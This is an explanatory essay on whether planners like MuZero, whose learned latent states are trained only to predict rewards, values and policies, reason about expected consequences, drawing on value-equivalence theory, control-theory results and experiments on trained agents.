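# Whether planning over latent states that do not depict the world counts as reasoning about expected consequences

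## What is a planner whose imagined states do not describe the world?

In artificial intelligence, a planner is a program that chooses an action by working out what could follow from each available action. A classical chess program, for example, tries moves and replies on an internal board, then scores the boards it reaches. Each of those boards describes a position that could arise in the real game. MuZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2019, learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games without being given the rules. It also searches ahead before it moves, but it searches through vectors of numbers. DeepMind trained these vectors only to yield correct predictions of rewards, long-run prospects and good moves, not to describe a board or a screen.

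This leaves it unclear what MuZero does when it plans. It may work out what its moves would bring about and pick the one with the best results, or it may only compute how good each move is, without representing the results at all. Either process could produce the same game of Go, so we cannot tell from the moves alone which one MuZero uses.

### Choosing by consequences

The ordinary picture of reasoning about consequences comes from decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates it with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Rain has a probability of 0.6. The walker can end up dry but encumbered (worth 5), wet (worth 0), or dry with free hands (worth 10). The expected utility of an act $A$ is the worth of each possible outcome $o$, weighted by the probability of that outcome if the walker performs $A$:

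$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

$U(o)$ is the outcome's utility. When $P_A(o)$ measures how confident the agent is, philosophers call it a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. An agent reasons about expected consequences if it chooses by representing what each option would bring about, how likely that is and how good it would be.

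Keeping these parts separate lets the walker revise one without changing the others. If the chance of rain falls to 0.4, leaving the umbrella is worth 6 and taking it is still worth 5, so the walker should leave it. The encyclopedia's variation keeps the original chance of rain but changes the utilities to 4, 2 and 8, which preserves the order of the outcomes but makes a soaking less bad. Leaving the umbrella is then worth 4.4 and taking it 4, so again the walker should leave it. A walker who had stored only the original totals, 5 for taking the umbrella and 4 for leaving it, would have made the same choice on the original day, but could have responded to a better forecast only by revising the totals themselves.

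### Rewards, policies and values

MuZero belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and receiving scores. The standard setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in a state $s$, picks an action $a$, receives a number called the reward, $r(s,a)$, and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. Here "state" means the whole situation at a moment, whereas in decision theory it means something outside the agent's control, such as rain.

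A policy $\pi$ is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total future reward to expect from there. Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Consistent Models and Values*, write it as

$$v^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{j}\, r(S_{t+j}, A_{t+j}) \;\Big|\; S_t = s\Big]$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Nobody has to add up an endless series to find this quantity, because value obeys a recursive rule, the Bellman equation:

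$$v^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\, v^{\pi}(s')\,\big]$$

Computing the right-hand side is called a Bellman update. Suppose an action gives an immediate reward of 1 and leads, with equal probability, to a state with value 10 or a state with value 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the action's value is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5.

This is expected utility with discounted reward as the utility. The sum also discards a lot of information. A different action that is certain to yield a reward of 5.5 and end the game has the same value, so the value alone can't distinguish the two actions.

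Model-free programs learn values or policies directly from experience and never predict what comes next. Others learn a world model, which predicts what follows from a state and an action, and then plan with it. MuZero has a world model in this sense, but the states it predicts do not describe the world.

### How MuZero chooses a move

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes a system built from three neural networks.

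The representation function $h$ maps recent observations to a vector called a latent state, $s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t)$. The input covers the last 8 board positions in Go and shogi, and the last 100 in chess so that the network can predict draws correctly. In Atari, it covers the last 32 frames and the 32 actions that led to them. The agent uses the latent state where a classical planner would use a description of the situation.

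The dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and a hypothetical action and returns a predicted reward and a new latent state, $r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$. Applying $g$ repeatedly to a series of hypothetical actions produces a rollout, a sequence of latent states computed without new observations. The prediction function $f$ takes any latent state and returns a policy and a value, $\mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f(s^k)$.

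To pick a move, MuZero grows a tree of latent states with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The tree starts from $s^0$, and each round of search, or simulation, adds one node. A simulation begins by walking down the existing tree. At each node it follows the action that maximises

$$Q(s,a) + P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}\left(c_1 + \log\frac{\sum_b N(s,b)+c_2+1}{c_2}\right)$$

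Here $Q$ is the average value that earlier simulations found after taking that action, $P$ is the probability the policy prediction gave it, and $N$ is the number of times the search has taken it. The constants are $c_1 = 1.25$ and $c_2 = 19652$. The second term is a bonus for actions that the policy network gives high probability and the search has rarely tried. At the edge of the tree, the program calls $g$ once to get a reward and a new latent state, and $f$ once to get a policy and value for that state. It then works back up the path, adding the discounted rewards to the discounted final value, and updates each $Q$. For a path with predicted rewards of 0 and 1, a final value of 10 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the estimate at the root is 0 + 0.9 + 8.1 = 9.

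MuZero runs 800 simulations for each move in board games and 50 in Atari. It then draws its real move with probabilities that depend on how often the search tried each action from the root.

Only scores, preferences and visit counts steer this search. The latent states are used just as input to $g$ and $f$. In the 2019 system, $g$ is deterministic, so each action leads to exactly one next latent state, and nothing in the tree corresponds to a 0.6 chance of rain. When the environment involves chance, the averaging over outcomes has to happen within the predicted rewards and values.

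### What the training rewards

A network's training objective, or loss, is the quantity that training drives down. Schrittwieser and colleagues take a recorded stretch of play, apply $h$ to the observations up to time $t$, and then apply $g$ for $K = 5$ steps using the actions that the agent really took. At each step they compare three predictions with three targets:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\big(E^{k}_{\text{reward}} + E^{k}_{\text{value}} + E^{k}_{\text{policy}}\big) + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

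Each $E^{k}$ measures the error of one prediction after $k$ imagined steps. The reward term compares the predicted reward with the reward $u$ actually received. The value term compares the predicted value with a target $z$. In board games $z$ is the final result, and in Atari it is the sum of the next several rewards plus a value estimate from a later search. The policy term trains the predicted policy to match $\pi$, the improved policy that tree search produced at that later point in the game. The last term only keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small. Training propagates the errors back through all five steps and adjusts $h$, $g$ and $f$ together.

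The training targets do not include the board or screen at time $t+3$, which affects the training of the rollout only through the numbers that a search from that position produced. Schrittwieser and colleagues therefore write that the internal state "has no semantics of environment state attached to it". Farquhar and colleagues add that there is no loss on the latent states, so the state that $g$ reaches after three imagined steps need not equal the state that $h$ computes from the real observations three steps later. The two states only have to yield the same rewards, values and policies. The general idea that a model should match the environment in the values it gives rise to, but may differ from it elsewhere, is called value equivalence.

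In *MuZero*, DeepMind's public account of the system, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) defend leaving detail out of the model by arguing that it is more useful to know that an umbrella will keep you dry than to model the pattern of the raindrops. The comparison is appealing but overstates what the system predicts, because "the umbrella will keep you dry" describes an outcome, if only coarsely. According to the same account, MuZero learns to predict how good the current position is, which action is best and how good the last action was, none of which is a description of an outcome like being dry.

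### Three ways to train a latent state

The latent states of other planners must meet stricter requirements. Dreamer, a family of agents that also learns inside its own world model, is trained to reconstruct its observations. Its third version, in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), learns compact representations of its sensory input by autoencoding, which means compressing an image into a small vector and training a decoder to recover the image from it. The world model then predicts future representations and rewards. The vector is a depicting state because the training makes the observation recoverable from it. But the vector must therefore also hold information of no use to the agent. In *MuDreamer*, Burchi and Timofte (2024) replaced the backgrounds of simulated control tasks with unrelated video and found that Dreamer concentrated on details of the background.

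Joint-embedding predictive architectures predict the next latent state without reconstructing the observation. One example is *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which has about 15 million parameters. An encoder turns each camera frame into a vector $z_t$, a predictor computes $\hat z_{t+1}$ from $z_t$ and an action, and the main loss is the squared distance $\lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2$ between the prediction and the encoding of the actual next frame. With this loss alone, the encoder could map every frame to the same vector, which would make every prediction perfect but useless. A second term therefore pushes the vectors to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution. Training uses no reward. To act, the system encodes a picture of the goal and searches for the actions whose predicted final state lies closest to it, so a new goal picture changes the plan without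 changing the world model. *Library of Hands* (Ahmad, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses LeWorldModel as its main world model for simulated robot control.

MuZero's latent states meet neither requirement. They are non-depicting states, answerable only to rewards, values and action choices.

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, rank these requirements from strongest to weakest. An encoding is observation-predictive if it and an action suffice to predict the reward and the next observation. It is self-predictive if they suffice to predict the reward and the next encoding. The weakest condition requires only that the encoding suffice to give the best achievable value of every action. They prove that each condition implies the next weaker one and that the converse can fail. In their survey of existing systems, they class MuZero's representation as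 "unknown" because it suffices for values and rewards, but its training includes no loss for predicting the next encoding. The ordering depends on including reward prediction in the two stronger conditions. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, points out that a state can support good forecasts of observations and still lose a distinction on which reward depends. LeWorldModel is trained without rewards, so it has no guarantee of preserving such distinctions.

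Many systems combine these training signals. MuDreamer keeps Dreamer's architecture but trains it to predict rewards, values, whether the episode continues, the action the agent has just taken and the model's next latent state. Burchi and Timofte include a decoder but block its errors from reaching the rest of the network, so reconstructing images does not affect what the latent states contain. EfficientZero, a successor of MuZero, adds a loss for predicting the next encoding. Kim groups it with MuZero as a model that keeps only what Bellman updates need, while Ni and colleagues class it as self-predictive, which fits the extra loss better. Work in 2026 is also moving towards these intermediate designs. For example, *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) describes a Dreamer-style agent that has no decoder and learns by predicting its next encoding. An argument about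 what MuZero lacks may therefore not apply to related systems.

### What "non-depicting" can mean

The claim that a latent state does not depict the world can mean three different things: its numbers are an arbitrary code, it merges situations that differ, or an imagined state may match no situation. The third is the most serious complaint.

Whether an agent reasons from consequences cannot depend on how its latent states are encoded if the choice of encoding makes no difference to anything it does. For any reversible scrambling $T$ of the latent vectors, $h$ could output $T(s)$ instead of $s$, and $g$ and $f$ could unscramble their input before they compute, with $g$ scrambling the new state again afterwards. Every predicted reward, value and policy would stay the same, and so would every move. LeWorldModel shows that latent states can also contain information about the visual scene without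 being trained to reconstruct it. Maes and colleagues trained a decoder afterwards on the model's latent vectors of 192 numbers, and it recovered the scene. In a task where the agent pushes a block, a linear readout of the block's position from these vectors correlated at 0.986 with the true position.

Merging is different, because no translator can restore information the encoder has discarded. Under the weakest condition Ni and colleagues define, two histories may share an encoding whenever each action's optimal value is the same after both. For example, an agent might choose between two doors, with coffee behind one and tea behind the other, each worth a reward of 1 and each ending the episode. No further reward is available after either door, so a single latent state can represent both outcomes without increasing MuZero's loss. If coffee later became worthless, that latent state would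 not indicate whether the agent had found coffee or tea.

Merging possibilities can be harmless, depending on how they are grouped. Decision theory itself uses outcomes that group many possibilities together. "Wet" covers many ways of getting wet, and the walker loses nothing by ignoring the differences. The walker groups possibilities by what happens, then assigns utilities to the groups. If an encoder groups possibilities purely by how much they are worth, the formula for expected utility still applies, but each "outcome" is already just an amount of worth, so the utility function adds nothing. MuZero's training permits this kind of merging but does not force it. Its states must also predict rewards and policies for several steps, which rules out many mergers, and a large network may keep distinctions that its loss never required. Finding out how much a trained network merges takes experiments.

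The last complaint is that MuZero's rollouts can break the rules of the game. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, was given the rules of each game, and its search used them to compute positions, exclude illegal moves and stop when a game ended. MuZero gets the list of legal moves from the environment only at the root of its search tree. Deeper in the tree, nothing forbids an illegal move, although the network quickly learns to give such moves little probability because they never occur in its training games. The search can also continue past the end of a game, where the network has been trained to keep predicting the same value. MuZero can therefore compute latent states that correspond to no board position, such as the state after an illegal chess move or after the third move following checkmate.

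The case is subtler when an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0. A deterministic $g$ must give a single latent state for both, and the best value for it is 5. That state might encode a gamble, in which case it would still represent something that expected utility theory can accommodate. But the loss would be just as low if the state's only relevant property were that $f$ assigns it a 5, even if no situation in the environment is worth 5.

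LeWorldModel's rollouts can go wrong too, and Maes and colleagues report that prediction errors accumulate as the planning horizon grows. But LeWorldModel's training compares each predicted state with the encoding of the real next frame, so a predicted state that matches nothing counts as a mistake. Ahmad and colleagues use the same kind of comparison to detect that a robot's controls have changed, by finding which action would bring the predicted state closest to the state that the camera then delivered. MuZero's training gives no reason to expect such a comparison to work, because an imagined state that resembles no encoding of a real observation still counts as correct if the reward, value and policy come out right. It is then difficult to say what would make the state wrong about the world.

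### Four questions

Whether a planner like this reasons about expected consequences depends on four questions. The first, about content, is whether its latent states represent the world, and so can be correct or mistaken, or are only intermediate results in a calculation of value. The second, about belief, is whether the agent has anything like credences about what its actions would bring about, distinct from its utilities, as the walker's forecast of rain is distinct from the walker's dislike of getting wet. The third, about justification, is whether the usual arguments for maximising expected utility apply to the agent. Those arguments concern agents with probabilities and utilities over outcomes, and it is not obvious that they apply to an agent that has only the expected utilities. The fourth, about readability, is whether people who inspect the agent can learn from its rollouts what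 it is about to do to the world.

The answers can differ. A latent state could have definite content that nobody manages to decode, and an agent could reliably choose the act with the highest expected utility even if nothing inside it represents an outcome.

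## How much of the world does a model trained only on value have to capture?

MuZero's training could still make its latent states match the board if no other states gave the right rewards, values and action choices. Whether this happens depends on how many different numbers the model has to get right. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) analysed this dependence in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* and quantified it for environments with finitely many states.

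### Value equivalence

Grimm and colleagues treat a model as a pair $m = (r, p)$, a reward function and a set of transition probabilities. For each policy $\pi$, the model has a Bellman operator $\mathcal{T}_\pi$, which performs the Bellman update with the model's own rewards and probabilities. It turns a function $v$ into a new function $\mathcal{T}_\pi v$, where $v$ can be any assignment of numbers to states, whether or not those numbers are the values of a real policy. Now take a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$. A model $\tilde m$, with operators $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$, is value equivalent to the environment with respect to these sets if

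$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and all } v \in \mathcal{V}.$$

A planner that uses only those policies and functions computes the same results with $\tilde m$ as with the true model.

A small example shows how much the two models can differ. An agent has two options. Option A leads to outcome $x$ or $z$ with equal chance, and option B always leads to outcome $w$. Neither option leads to a fourth outcome, $y$. There are no rewards along the way and no discounting, and the values are 10 for $x$, 10 for $y$, 0 for $z$ and 4 for $w$. Option A is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 and option B is worth 4, so the agent should pick A.

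Suppose the agent's model replaces $x$ with $y$, so that A leads to $y$ or $z$ with equal probability. A is still worth 5 in the model, and the agent still picks it. Half the time, A actually leads to $x$, an outcome to which the model assigned zero probability.

Other errors are just as harmless to this choice. Write $p_x$, $p_y$, $p_z$ and $p_w$ for the probabilities that the model gives to the four outcomes of option A. Value equivalence requires only that

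$$10\,p_x + 10\,p_y + 0\,p_z + 4\,p_w = 5,$$

and the probabilities must add up to 1. A model in which A leads to $x$ with probability 1/6 and to $w$ with probability 5/6 also satisfies this, although it leaves out the bad outcome $z$ entirely. For option B the right-hand side is 4, and a model can reach 4 by sending B to $x$ with probability 0.4 and to $z$ with probability 0.6, which turns a certainty into a gamble. An agent whose model made both of these errors would take A to be the safer option. It would still pick A, and for the correct totals of 5 and 4.

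### How the set of admissible models shrinks

Every function added to $\mathcal{V}$ adds an equation that the model must satisfy. For option A, a function that assigns 0 to $y$ but otherwise agrees with the values above requires $10\,p_x + 4\,p_w = 5$. Subtracting this from the first equation leaves $10\,p_y = 0$, so the model can no longer substitute $y$ for $x$. A model that gives $x$ a probability of 1/6 and $w$ a probability of 5/6 still satisfies both equations. A third function, which assigns 1 to $w$ and 0 to everything else, rules out that model because the real option A never leads to $w$, so $p_w$ must be 0. The only remaining solution is the true one, an even chance of $x$ or $z$.

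Grimm and colleagues prove that, in general, adding policies or functions can shrink the set of equivalent models but never enlarge it. The true model always stays in the set, provided the class of models under consideration contains it. Once $\Pi$ contains every policy and $\mathcal{V}$ every function, only the true model can remain.

It doesn't take infinitely many functions to get there. A model that gives the right updates for two functions also gives them for every weighted sum of the two, so a new function helps only if it isn't a weighted sum of those already in the set. Policies behave similarly, and one policy for each action, always taking that action, covers all the others. For an environment with $|\mathcal{S}|$ states, $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions and known rewards, Grimm and colleagues give a bound on the dimension of the set of equivalent models, meaning the number of independent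 quantities in the transition probabilities that are still free to vary:

$$\dim \le |\mathcal{S}|\,\big(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}| - mk\big)$$

Here $m$ is the number of policies, excluding any that is a combination of the others, with weights that may differ from state to state. Similarly, $k$ is the number of functions, excluding any that is a weighted sum of the others. The two numbers multiply because the model is tested on each function under each policy. The bound is zero when $m$ and $k$ both reach their maximums, which are the number of actions for $m$ and the number of states for $k$.

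Four Rooms, a standard test environment in which an agent walks around a small grid, has 104 states and 4 actions in the version Grimm and colleagues used in later work. With four independent policies, the bound is 42,848 for a single function, falls by 416 with each further function, and reaches zero at the 104th. With only one policy, it never falls below 32,448, however many functions we add, because one policy tests only one mixture of actions in each state.

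Designers often want a model that captures less than the whole environment. Models are usually learned by maximum likelihood, which makes the recorded transitions as probable as possible. If the model is too simple to represent the environment fully, this method trades off accuracy across all the transitions, including those that don't affect value. Grimm and colleagues prove that it can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available. They also restricted the complexity of learned models in Four Rooms and two other small environments. Agents planning with models trained for value equivalence did better than agents using maximum likelihood, especially under the tightest restrictions.

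Grimm and colleagues tentatively count MuZero as an application of the principle, with an unusually rich set of functions. MuZero can predict a value as a distribution over many narrow ranges, or bins, and each bin then acts as a separate function. In the example, bins would require the model to give option A an even chance of an outcome worth 10 or one worth 0. This excludes the model that sends A mostly to $w$, but not the model that puts $y$ in place of $x$, because even the finest bins can't separate two outcomes with the same value.

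### Proper value equivalence

Most functions of states are not the value of any policy, and a planner has little use for them. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, therefore dropped the free choice of functions. A model is proper value equivalent with respect to a set of policies $\Pi$ if every policy in the set has the same value in the model as in the environment:

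$$\mathcal{M}^{\infty}(\Pi) = \{\tilde m : \tilde v_\pi = v_\pi \ \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi\}$$

The infinity sign refers to the number of times the Bellman operator is applied. A single application tests the model's prediction for the next step. After $k$ applications, the test covers only the total over $k$ steps, so errors at individual steps can cancel out. In the limit, the starting function no longer affects the result, and the test covers only the policy's value.

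Unlike the original condition, this one can allow many models even when $\Pi$ contains all policies. Suppose a game has an animated background that never affects the score. A model that freezes the background at one picture gives every policy its correct value, and there is one such model for each picture. These models would all fail the original condition, because $\mathcal{V}$ would include a function that assigns 1 to states with a particular background and 0 to the rest.

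A model can also be wrong about everything that happens and still get the values right. Grimm and colleagues construct an environment that moves around a ring of states, and a model in which each state leads only to itself. In a ring of two states, if the reward is 1 for leaving the first state and 0 for leaving the second, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the states are worth about 5.26 and 4.74. A model in which the agent stays in its starting state forever gives the same values if the reward per step is 0.526 in the first state and 0.474 in the second. MuZero's training would penalise this model because MuZero is also trained to predict each reward. With the rewards fixed at 1 and 0, only a model that alternates between the two states gets both values right.

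In a third case, Grimm and colleagues trained models of Four Rooms to be proper value equivalent, then ran 5,000 trajectories of the best policy through one picked at random. Many of the moves were diagonal, which the environment does not allow. The effects of these moves on value have to cancel out, since the policy has the same value in the model as in the environment.

All of these models are nevertheless good enough to plan with. Suppose the best policy in the model were worse in the real environment than some other policy. Each policy has the same value in both, so the other policy would also be better in the model, which is a contradiction. For this argument to work, $\Pi$ must include every deterministic policy, meaning every policy that always takes the same action in the same state, but it need not include any others. If $\Pi$ lacks the only optimal policy, the model may undervalue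 it, and a planner using the model would then choose a worse one.

Requiring the right value under every policy also rules out some errors that looked harmless. Suppose $x$ and $y$ in the example are rooms rather than final outcomes. The agent gets 10 in room $x$ by pressing the left button and 10 in room $y$ by pressing the right one, and the other button gives nothing. Both rooms are worth 10 to an agent that acts well, so a model that puts $y$ in place of $x$ still gives option A its optimal value of 5. But the policy of choosing A and then always pressing left is worth 5 in the environment and 0 in the model, so the model does not meet the requirement. A proper value equivalent model can freely substitute one outcome for another only if the two have the same value under every policy, as two final outcomes of equal worth do.

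### What MuZero's loss guarantees

Grimm and colleagues also connect proper value equivalence to MuZero's training. They simplify its loss $\ell^{\mu}$ to squared errors in reward and value, and assume that the largest error in value is not too far above the typical one. For a policy $\pi$ that generates the training data, they then show that

$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\ell^{\mu}\big] \;\ge\; \big(\ell^{K}_{\{\pi\},\infty}\big)^2$$

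where $C$ is a positive constant. The right-hand side is the square of the model's error when it updates the true value of $\pi$ over $K$ steps. Driving MuZero's loss to zero therefore also drives this error to zero.

The guarantee of optimal planning requires a model that gives correct values for all deterministic policies, but this bound covers only one policy. If MuZero's policy always chose option A, its loss would not depend on what the model predicted for option B. A model that sent B to $x$ for certain, with a value of 10, would fit the data perfectly. The planner would then switch to B and receive 4, and the new data would correct the model. But if the model valued B at 1 when it was really worth 8, the planner would have little reason to try it, and the error could last. The single-policy bound also gives a reason to expect mistakes about policies unlike those that produced the training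 data.

To cover more policies, Grimm and colleagues stored 128 earlier versions of MuZero's policy and value function and trained the model to predict those older values as well. The median score across 57 Atari games rose slightly, with 500 million frames of play for each game, but the effect was uneven. The score in Road Runner rose from about 152,000 to 572,000, while the score in James Bond fell from about 23,500 to 13,700. In a test over all the games, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was 0.044.

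The guarantee also requires exactly equal values, which a trained network only approximates. In the example, A stays ahead as long as the model's values for A and B are each off by less than 0.5. In a long game with many near-ties, the margin for error may be far smaller. Grimm and colleagues list the effect of approximation among the open problems, along with guarantees for smaller sets of policies.

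### When costs reveal the whole state

Control theory offers a case in which predicting value forces a model to capture nearly everything. In linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, a state $s_t$ changes linearly under a control $u_t$, and the controller sees only a noisy linear function $o_t$ of the state:

$$s_{t+1} = F s_t + G u_t + \text{noise}, \qquad o_t = H s_t + \text{noise}, \qquad c_t = s_t^{\top} Q s_t + u_t^{\top} R u_t$$

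The noise follows a bell curve, and the aim is to keep the average cost $c_t$ low. Engineers who know the matrices solve this problem in two steps. A Kalman filter computes the best estimate of the state from past observations and controls, and a linear rule turns that estimate into a control.

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Understanding State Representation Learning in MuZero*, showed that a program can learn a near-optimal controller without knowing the matrices, by predicting costs but not observations. The full analysis is in the two parts of *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, which cover tasks of fixed length (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) and tasks without a fixed end (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

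The program first applies random controls and records what happens. It then fits a formula, $\lVert M h_t \rVert^2$ plus a constant, that predicts the total cost of the next several steps from the recent history $h_t$ of observations and controls. The vector $z_t = M h_t$ becomes the latent state, so its squared length predicts upcoming cost up to a constant. Next, the program learns how $z_t$ changes under each control and computes the best control rule for the learned model.

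Predicting the cost of several steps matters because the cost of a single step may not reflect the whole state. Take two carts at position 1, one at rest and the other moving towards zero at speed 1, and let the cost be the square of the position. Both carts have a cost of 1 now. One step later, the first still has a cost of 1 and the second has a cost of 0, so the total over two steps reveals the difference in speed. Tian and colleagues assume that every part of the state eventually shows up in the costs in this way, a condition called cost observability.

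Under this and some other standard conditions, the gap between the learned controller's average cost and the lowest possible cost shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/T$, where $T$ is the length of the recorded trajectory. The latent state also approaches the Kalman filter's estimate, apart from an invertible linear change of coordinates. A linear decoder could therefore recover the estimated position and speed of a cart from $z_t$, although the training targets contained neither.

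Much of this depends on the restriction to linear models. All vectors of the same length predict the same cost, so an unrestricted encoder could merge many different states and still fit the cost formula. A linear encoder can't, because if $M h_t$ has the right length for every possible history, then $M$ is fixed except for a rotation or reflection. The random controls also help by making the histories vary in every direction. MuZero uses nonlinear networks and learns from games it plays to win, so neither condition applies to it.

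Even the leftover rotation can cause errors. In the MuZero-style version of the method, Tian and colleagues learn the latent dynamics by predicting the costs one step later, so the encoder and the dynamics may end up with different rotations. The predicted next state then has the right length and gives the right cost, but its coordinates differ from the encoder's, so applying the dynamics to it again gives a wrong result. Tian and colleagues fix this with an extra calculation that aligns each predicted state with the encoding of what actually came next. MuZero's training doesn't include this comparison, but it predicts several steps ahead, which Tian and colleagues regard as another way to avoid the problem. Their proof doesn't cover that version because the mathematics becomes much harder, so the positive result applies to a close relative of MuZero rather than to MuZero itself.

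### Moving along a level set

A system from October 2026 makes deliberate use of the freedom that value equivalence allows. In *VPFlow*, Hu and Xu (2026) train an agent on a fixed collection of recorded trajectories and then ask it to reach new goals. If a trajectory took $d$ steps to get from a state to a goal, and each step costs 1 until the goal, then the value of that state for that goal is

$$-\frac{1-\gamma^{d}}{1-\gamma}$$

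With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $d = 10$, this is about −9.6. Hu and Xu train the encoder, the world model and the value function together to produce this quantity at every imagined latent state. The loss doesn't compare an imagined state with the encoding of a real observation, so the imagined state can lie anywhere on the right level set, which is the set of all latent states with the same value for the goal.

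On 17 simulated navigation and manipulation datasets that give the agent the environment's state directly, VPFlow reached the goal 63.2% of the time, compared with 32.9% for the best model-free method tested. On 13 datasets with camera images, the rates were 37.6% and 27.5%. Hu and Xu also trained a version of the same system to predict the next encoding instead. On the four datasets where they tested it, the error in predicted latent states was between ten and a hundred million times smaller, but the success rate did not improve on any. It fell from 78.4% to 28.0% on one dataset and from 79.2% to zero on another.

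These results show that a planner can succeed with imagined states that lie far from the encodings of real ones. They are weaker evidence that predicting states is harmful. Success fell to zero because of the kind of collapse that LeWorldModel's second loss term prevents, and the system tested had no such term. Much of VPFlow's success also comes from searching over the random inputs to a network that produces actions resembling those in the data. When Hu and Xu replaced this with a standard search over the actions themselves, average success across all 30 datasets fell from 52.1% to 10.0%. LeWorldModel searches over actions, which may partly explain why it scored zero on 12 of the 13 image datasets.

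VPFlow's latent states are also more constrained than a single level set suggests. The value for one goal reflects only how many steps away that goal is. But the world model doesn't take the goal as an input, so one imagined state has to give the right value for every goal that lies ahead on the trajectory. Together, these values narrow down the latent state, much as distances to several landmarks can fix a position on a map. The extra functions narrowed down the outcomes of option A in the same way.

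### What value equivalence leaves open

The model that put $y$ in place of $x$ was wrong about what would happen. We could tell because the model's states and the environment's states had the same names. In their work on value equivalence, Grimm and colleagues take this for granted by assuming that the agent already has a well-defined set of states. They leave to future work whether training for value equivalence would favour particular ways of representing those states. MuZero has to form its own latent states, which have no names.

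Suppose MuZero computes a latent state for the result of option A and predicts a value of 5. We could interpret that latent state as an even chance of $x$ or $z$, or as an even chance of $y$ or $z$. The equations hold under both interpretations, but the latent state describes the world correctly under only one of them.

Adding policies and functions doesn't settle which interpretation is correct. With enough of them we could solve for the model's transition probabilities, but these would be the probabilities of moving from one vector to another. The equations constrain a model's outputs, and they would still hold if the vectors meant nothing. If a vector represents $x$ rather than $y$, it must do so because of some further fact, such as which observations lead the encoder to produce it or what the agent does with it.

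## What do trained latent planners predict well, and where do they fail?

Planning is guaranteed to be optimal only when the values are exact, but trained networks approximate them. Experiments on trained agents show where the errors appear and how much they affect planning.

### More search in Go and in Atari

Schrittwieser and colleagues tested MuZero's model by letting the trained program search for longer than it had during training. Longer searches rely more on the model, so large errors in it should keep the extra time from improving play. In Go, they trained MuZero with 800 simulations per move, which take about 0.1 seconds, and then allowed it up to 10 seconds. It matched AlphaZero at these longer thinking times, although AlphaZero computed its positions from the real rules. MuZero's training compares the model's predictions with recorded play only up to five steps ahead, so it had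 never directly corrected predictions deeper in the tree.

Extra search helped much less in Atari than in Go. MuZero's average score over the 57 Atari games rose slightly as the search grew from 50 simulations, the number used in training, to about 100. It then levelled off, and fell a little with much longer searches. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this is because the model is less accurate in Atari. But there may also have been less left to gain, since MuZero still played well with a single simulation, when it just follows its policy network. That network had probably learned to imitate the results of search. We can't tell from the plateau alone how much each cause contributed.

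The Go result measures the playing strength of the whole system, including the contributions of its policy and value networks. The system could therefore play well even if its predictions are poor for moves that the search rarely tries.

Extra steps through the dynamics function may also help by adding computation about the current position. MuZero slightly outplayed AlphaZero in Go with a smaller network at each node of the search tree (16 blocks of layers instead of 20). Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that its latent states may store intermediate results, which each further step refines. If so, a rollout is only partly a forecast of later positions.

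### Two latent states for the same moment

Nothing in MuZero's loss requires the latent state imagined for the third step to match the encoding of what the agent then observes. De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, compared the two kinds of state along whole paths:

$$\text{encoded: } h(o_0),\; h(o_1),\; h(o_2),\dots \qquad \text{imagined: } h(o_0),\; g(h(o_0),a_0),\; g(g(h(o_0),a_0),a_1),\dots$$

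De Vries and colleagues trained small MuZero agents on MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The car's position and velocity fully describe the situation, and the agents they plotted had latent states of four numbers. The states these agents encoded from observations formed a bent and stretched map of position and velocity, although they were not trained to produce one. When the dynamics function predicted the same drive from the same starting vector, the imagined path left this map and moved into a different region of the latent space. De Vries and colleagues saw this repeatedly, in different experiments and training runs.

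This rules out one simple account of what makes a rollout about a particular future. On that account, an imagined state is about the third step because the agent will be in that state at the third step. In these agents, the imagined state differs from the one the agent later reaches, even when the agent takes exactly the actions it imagined and everything goes as predicted. A mismatch between the two therefore doesn't show that the forecast was wrong.

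The rollout could still carry information about that future in a different form. The dynamics function might represent the car's position one way and the encoder another, as long as the prediction function can use both. To test how much information the imagined states retain, de Vries and colleagues "blindfolded" their agents, letting them observe the car only at fixed intervals and rely on their latent dynamics in between. All versions still solved MountainCar with one observation every 10 steps, although training had used rollouts of only three. With longer gaps most versions got worse, but one still succeeded with up to 200 steps between observations. These results come from a single run of each version.

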